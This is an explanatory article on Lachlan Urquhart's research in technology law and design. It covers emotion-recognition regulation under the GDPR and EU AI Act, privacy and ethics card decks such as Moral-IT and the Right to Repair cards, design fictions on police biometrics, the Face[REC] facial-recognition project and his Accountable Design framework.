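In *This time with feeling?* (2019), Urquhart and Andrew McStay, who studies emotional AI at Bangor University, asked what would happen when companies tried to fix the inaccuracy of facial coding. They argued that a more accurate system would need data about what is happening inside a person's body, what the person is experiencing and their surroundings. The paper examines what this means for privacy and data protection outside the home. An online summary by their research group, the Emotional AI Lab, *This time with feeling, the failure of facial coding and what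 next* (2019), adds that many people had been quick to call facial coding pseudoscience but had thought less about the industry's remedies. If they are right, criticism of these systems as inaccurate could lead to more surveillance.

The GDPR protects such data unevenly. Häuselmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, point out that it gives extra protection to special categories of data, and that emotions are not among them. Heart rate and skin conductance get that protection as health data, but a facial expression gets it only if the system uses it to identify someone. Companies that followed the path McStay and Urquhart describe would face stricter rules for the bodily data, while a cruder system that analysed only faces would avoid them. If a system identifies nobody, the GDPR may not apply. Häuselmann and colleagues give the example of a billboard at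 Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements by the age, gender and mood of the people in front of it.

*Legal Provocations* noted that the draft AI Act treated commercial emotion sensing as low risk, although EU data protection authorities wanted a ban. The adopted Act, by contrast, has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025 and classes other emotion recognition as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons.

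*Working with Affective Computing*, by Urquhart and colleagues, is also about the workplace and examines how the UK public perceives AI-enabled surveillance of workers. The EU's ban does not generally protect workers in the UK, because it has left the EU.

Vehicles are a harder case because only some of them are workplaces. McStay and Urquhart examined sensing inside vehicles in *In cars (are we really safest of all?)* (2022). The ban does not apply in a private car, but an employer who wanted a camera to detect anger in a delivery driver's cab would have to show that it served safety.

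In shops and other public places, the current protection against emotion recognition is mainly a notice. Since August 2026, deployers have had to inform people exposed to it, but the Act does not require a shop to let customers refuse. By the argument of *Legal Provocations*, the notice is an explanation that supports hardly any action, since a customer who objects can only leave.

### His place in wider debates about AI risk

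In Urquhart's work on the Act, risk means harm to health, safety and fundamental rights from systems that people already use or soon will. Neither *Legal Provocations* nor his University of Edinburgh profile discusses extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. The university lists him as a co-investigator on a £3.2 million project on the governance of trustworthy autonomous systems and a £9.75 million doctoral training centre for responsible natural language processing.

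Urquhart and colleagues come closest to those subjects when they quote the draft's preamble on building in constraints that a system cannot itself override. They treat such constraints as one more requirement for human oversight and do not consider a system that tries to escape them. They also do not cover the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, because it was not in the Commission's proposal. The duties they analyse depend on a system's intended purpose and setting. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its developer cannot study one workplace and design the controls to fit it.

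## Card decks, design fictions and the Accountable Design framework

The GDPR and the AI Act set out what companies must achieve, in language that few designers read. Urquhart and his co-authors have tried to make these laws easier for designers to use, mostly through packs of cards. Each card has a picture and a few plain lines on a legal rule or an ethical question, and a team works through a selection while its product is still an idea. People can sort, rank and swap the cards without learning a new tool.

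Three decks make up most of this work. The earliest study, *Playing the Legal Card* (Luger, Urquhart and colleagues, 2015), tested a set of privacy by design cards while the EU was still negotiating the GDPR. Urquhart and Peter Craigon, a Nottingham researcher, then widened the subject to ethics and security in *The Moral-IT Deck*. *The Right to Repair (R2R) Cards* (Urquhart, Lechelt and colleagues, 2024) presents the newest deck, which covers repair.

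| Deck | Purpose | Contents | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy by design ideation cards | Make designers aware of the coming EU data protection rules | 35 cards describing systems, users, constraints and regulation | 21 designers in four workshops |
| Moral-IT deck | Help a team find the risks in its technology and plan safeguards | 52 cards in four suits: privacy, security, law and ethics | 20 people in five workshops, 16 from research and four from industry |
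| Right to Repair cards | Explain the law on longer-lasting connected devices | 90 requirements from 25 UK and EU laws and standards | 37 workshop participants |

### A card exercise on car insurance

Teams use the Moral-IT cards with a large printed sheet, the impact assessment board, which has rows for risks, safeguards and practical obstacles. The industry group consisted of four people from finance, software and human resources. As the appendix to *The Moral-IT Deck* and the workshop transcripts show, their exercise went like this:

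1. They chose a system that sets the price of insurance by the customer's behaviour, and concentrated on tracking cars.
2. They wrote down the main ethical risk: discrimination and limits on people's autonomy.
3. They went through the deck for related risks and cut their choices to five. One participant proposed Data Security, thinking of all the movements the system would record. The group preferred Location Privacy as more specific. The questions on that card are whether the technology collects users' location, why, and whether it needs to.
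4. They ranked the five. One participant explained that autonomy concerns the driver's own choices, while bias concerns what the insurer allows different groups to do. Another called bias "in ethical terms the worst", and the others gave way. Overt Bias and Prejudice came first, followed by Autonomy and Agency, User Empowerment and Negotiability, Privacy in Public, and Location Privacy.
5. They picked five more cards as safeguards: Meaningful Transparency, Duty of Care, Consumer Protection, Taking Responsibilities, and Limited Data Collection.
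6. As obstacles they recorded Resilience and Low Redundancy, and the Precautionary Principle.

The finished board only outlines a plan. Limited Data Collection could mean that the car sends the insurer a single monthly score, much as an app on the IoT Databox would. It could also mean that the insurer keeps a full record of journeys for one year instead of three. Somebody still has to choose between these two products, which would treat drivers very differently.

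The last card, Precautionary Principle, is also oddly placed. In the deck published by the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute, its question is whether the team should proceed at all ("Just because you can, should you?"). The group filed it under difficulties of implementation, so a team can fill in every row without deciding whether to drop the product.

### What the designers did with the law

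In the 2015 workshops, each group had 30 minutes to design a system described on one card, and turned over the other cards at intervals. The legal cards came last so that the researchers could see who had already thought about data protection.

Three of the four groups considered users' data from the start. The exception was a group made up mainly of systems architects, who were designing a car that takes over from bad drivers, for people with criminal records or on probation. They decided to store data in the car, chiefly so that the company would have nothing to hand over if the police came asking. When they turned over the card on explicit consent, they proposed projecting the terms onto the windscreen and treating the start of the engine as agreement. Then one of them saw the problem: "We've just designed the Ubicomp equivalent of terms and conditions." (Ubicomp, or ubiquitous computing,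 means computing built into everyday surroundings.)

The most experienced group came up with a better design for a wearable health monitor, a charm bracelet on which each bead stands for one type of data. The wearer clips on a bead to share that data and takes it off to stop. This makes consent visible and easy to withdraw on a device without a screen. But the group had also drawn cards requiring a high level of user control and a product for "everyone", so the legal card alone does not explain the design.

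Cost changed another group's design more than law did. The group began with a health device in the bloodstream that sent all its data to satellites, but reduced it to something like a fitness band after drawing the "low cost" card. The simpler design made the legal cards much easier to satisfy.

At the end, every group ranked the legal cards second in importance, behind the system and its users. This is weak evidence of their priorities at work, because they gave the ranking to the people who had made the cards, after a session built around the cards. Most participants had little legal training and, Luger and colleagues report, felt ill-equipped to act as regulators. Two groups asked for more detail on when a company must report a data breach. The systems architects preferred to leave the law to an outside expert, while others suggested that teams could call in a new specialist, the "regulation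 designer".

Urquhart later took a larger GDPR deck to a range of organisations, where interface designers, programmers and business strategists tried it. According to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Aligning IT Law and Human Computer Interaction* (2017), participants used the closing focus group to ask about their own cases. Small companies often had no legal department to ask, and participants thought the cards would help them work out which questions to raise. The cards seem to have been useful here partly because they gave participants a chance to talk to a lawyer.

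Urquhart and Craigon make the stronger claim that the Moral-IT deck "levelled the playing field" in discussions of ethics. Groups usually divided the pack, so each person held cards that the others had not seen and had to explain them. The transcripts show people doing this, but the study had no comparison group without cards, and participants in the four research groups already worked together, so it is hard to tell how much the cards changed who spoke.

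Urquhart and Craigon accept that the cards can start a discussion of a difficult design problem without supplying the answer. In one case, a research group was building a camera system to track how people interact with games, and feared that the public would misunderstand what the system stored. The group considered showing data as a liquid that fills a container, or as a memory stick that swells as files are added. They then wondered whether such pictures were "parlour tricks" that would mislead people about how the system worked, but reached no conclusion.

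They also acknowledge that printed cards go out of date when the law changes. The designers in 2015 worried about having to report breaches within 24 hours, as the draft GDPR had proposed, whereas the Moral-IT card gives the final limit of 72 hours. A companion Legal-IT deck summarises five European legal frameworks. One of these, the 2016 directive on network security, has since been replaced by a new directive, and another, the draft e-Privacy Regulation, never became law. Blank cards and stickers help keep the decks current, but only if someone keeps checking for legal changes.

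### Repairing connected devices

Like an ordinary lamp, a smart lamp stops working when a part breaks, but it can also stop when its maker ends software updates or closes the online service it relies on. Design Informatics' *Right to Repair Cards* attributes electronic waste to such combined failures of hardware, software and data management, and to planned obsolescence, which means making products that need early replacement. These problems also impose a cost that falls hardest on households that cannot afford a new device.

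The deck came out of a £1.25 million project that Urquhart led. The project's annual report (Fixing the Future, 2024) describes workshops at which participants complained that a warranty often lapses if anyone but the manufacturer attempts a repair, sometimes even if they only try to find the fault. Independent repairers therefore avoid the work. Participants also feared that manufacturers would use software to slow devices down. Some worried that a device designed for easy repair might be less durable.

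The relevant rules are spread across ecodesign, cybersecurity, consumer and data protection law. Some cover a product's design, and others cover spare parts after sale or recycling at the end of its life. Collecting them in one deck saves a designer from finding and reading 25 documents. Horizon (2024) invited people from across the supply chain, including designers, product managers, engineers, lawyers and repairers, to workshops to evaluate how useful the cards were for reflecting on legal obligations and moving towards more sustainable design.

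But the main obstacle may be commercial pressure rather than ignorance of the law. Fixing the Future found that product designers believed they could make more sustainable products but were often not asked to, because of pressure from time, cost and competitors. A card cannot remove that pressure, but it can give a designer a legal argument to put to a manager, which is probably more persuasive than an environmental one.

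### From the workshop to the product

The evaluations of the privacy and Moral-IT decks report no follow-up to see whether the safeguards reached a finished product. This is a common gap. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) recounts that Hsieh and colleagues reviewed 161 card decks and noted that most emphasise the early stage of generating ideas. Changes are easiest to make at that stage, but a company has many later chances to reverse them.

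Members of the industry group in the Moral-IT workshops said that they normally start from the law and treat ethics as secondary. They worried that a less scrupulous competitor would enter the same market and undercut a company that spent money on safeguards. Urquhart and Craigon reply that tools like theirs have to fit a company's business practices and ideally improve them. They propose using the deck throughout development, including on prototypes, to "confirm" its value as a design tool. That confirmation is still needed, because the workshops showed that people will discuss ethics with the cards but not that they build anything differently.

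*Card Mapper* (Darzentas, Velt and colleagues, 2019), which Urquhart co-wrote, looked at collecting data on how groups use cards and identified a need to capture the reasons for a design, including notes and discarded cards. With such a record, an auditor could return a year later and check the insurer's app against its board. A more demanding test would be to give some teams the cards and others an ordinary legal briefing, then compare what they release.

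A completed board could also mislead, because it might help a company show under the GDPR's accountability principle that it had considered a risk, without proving that the company had dealt with it. Urquhart and Craigon anticipated this misuse in the 2020 preprint of *The Moral-IT Deck*, and did not want a checklist that would make a design "ethical" once followed.

### Design fictions about police technology

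Cards work best when a team already has a product in mind. For emerging technologies, Urquhart also uses design fiction, a realistic story or mock-up of a future technology, to draw out people's reactions before the technology exists. Craigon and colleagues combined the two methods by writing a fiction about automated data sharing in the food system, then using the Moral-IT cards to discuss its benefits, harms and possible remedies.

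Urquhart and Diana Miranda, a criminologist at the University of Stirling, worked with Irena Connon and Alex Laffer to apply design fiction to policing. Edinburgh Law School's *Biometric AI Futures in Law Enforcement Report* (2023) describes the project's three parts. The team began with a rapid systematic review of academic and policy literature on the social, ethical and legal issues that biometric AI raises for law enforcement. They then wrote three fictions, about live facial recognition, emotion recognition and DNA phenotyping, which predicts an unknown person's appearance from their DNA. Finally, they held a roundtable with expert stakeholders to discuss these technologies and how difficult it is to build trust in them.

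The choice of technologies is useful because errors in each have different consequences. Facial recognition can lead officers to stop the wrong person. Emotion recognition can make a nervous person look dangerous, and that person has no document to prove what they felt. A DNA prediction can cast suspicion on everyone with a similar appearance.

Design fiction lets people object to a technology before the police buy it, but its writers decide what goes wrong. If the camera correctly identifies a wanted man, readers will tend to discuss safeguards, and if it picks out an innocent teenager, they may discuss a ban. The method shows what people think about a possible future, but very little about how likely that future is. A roundtable of experts also leaves out most of the people the police would scan.

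### Face[REC] and the option of a ban

Urquhart and Miranda's current project, Face[REC], includes the public. It runs from August 2026 to April 2027 and is funded by the Scottish Institute for Policing Research. The project concerns live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of people passing a camera with images in a police database. Edinburgh Law School lists risks to privacy and freedom of assembly, as well as inaccuracy and bias by ethnicity, race and gender.

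The project will analyse the fragmented rules in the UK and the EU, use co-design and futures methods to learn what concerns citizens and police, and produce and evaluate a new card deck.

Scotland has no statute specifically on live facial recognition. As of 2025, Police Scotland was not using it and was still considering whether to adopt it. If it did, general law would apply. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows the police to process biometric data to identify people only where this is strictly necessary, and the Human Rights Act protects private life and assembly. Scotland also has a Biometrics Commissioner, whose statutory code of practice has covered police use of biometric data since November 2022. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled against South Wales Police, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. That ruling does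 not bind Scottish courts, though they would probably take it seriously. The AI Act's restrictions on the technology do not apply to Scottish police.

Urquhart says that the project will consider different regulatory approaches and use what citizens and police contribute "to co-design what appropriate and responsible governance should look like". That governance could include a ban. But the project's stated aim is to explore how Scotland can adopt a higher standard of ethics and governance for facial recognition in policing, which makes it easier to propose conditions on its use than a ban. A participant who wants a ban may end up helping to improve the rules for watchlists, and the police could later cite that participation as public support for the technology.

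The planned deck adds to this concern. It is meant to support deliberation between policymakers, academics, police and regulators. Citizens are not listed, although they take part in the earlier research. Urquhart and Craigon's claim that cards can "democratise" ethical discussion rests on workshops among colleagues. Giving participants the same number of cards does not remove the difference in power between a police commander and someone whom officers have repeatedly stopped by mistake.

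The organisers could reduce the problem by offering a ban as an option from the start and publishing the views of those who choose it. Even then, the workshops could only inform the decision to approve or forbid the cameras. The authority to make that decision would have to come from Parliament, the courts and the bodies that oversee the police.

### Accountable Design

Urquhart's 2026 book presents design methods and a broader framework for putting Accountable Design into practice. iHub's *Accountable Design*, which announced a talk he was due to give at a Dutch research centre in September 2026, defines it as an approach for "folding legal values into human centred design processes". Urquhart applies the approach to AI-enabled Internet of Things systems, which he calls Clever Computing.

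Accountable Design is a broader term than Urquhart's earlier one, user-centric regulation. According to the publisher's description of his *Accountable Design* (2026), the aim is to design "legally accountable technologies" through closer collaboration between designers and lawyers. This fits the card workshops, where designers repeatedly wanted someone to answer their legal questions. The description names four values: privacy, security, trust and safety.

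The chapter titles of *Accountable Design* pair three of these values with settings: privacy with cities, security with homes, and trust with biometrics. Safety has no case study of its own. The pairings follow Urquhart's earlier research on consent in sensor-filled streets, insecure home devices and emotional AI.

Trust is the hardest of the three to treat as a legal value. A designer can trace privacy and security to specific duties in the GDPR, but no law obliges people to trust a camera, and sometimes they are right not to. A police force could win trust with friendly signs and good publicity while its system kept misidentifying people. Designers who aim for trust therefore need to show that it is deserved. For live facial recognition, that would mean publishing error rates for different ethnic groups and saying what happened to people the system wrongly flagged.
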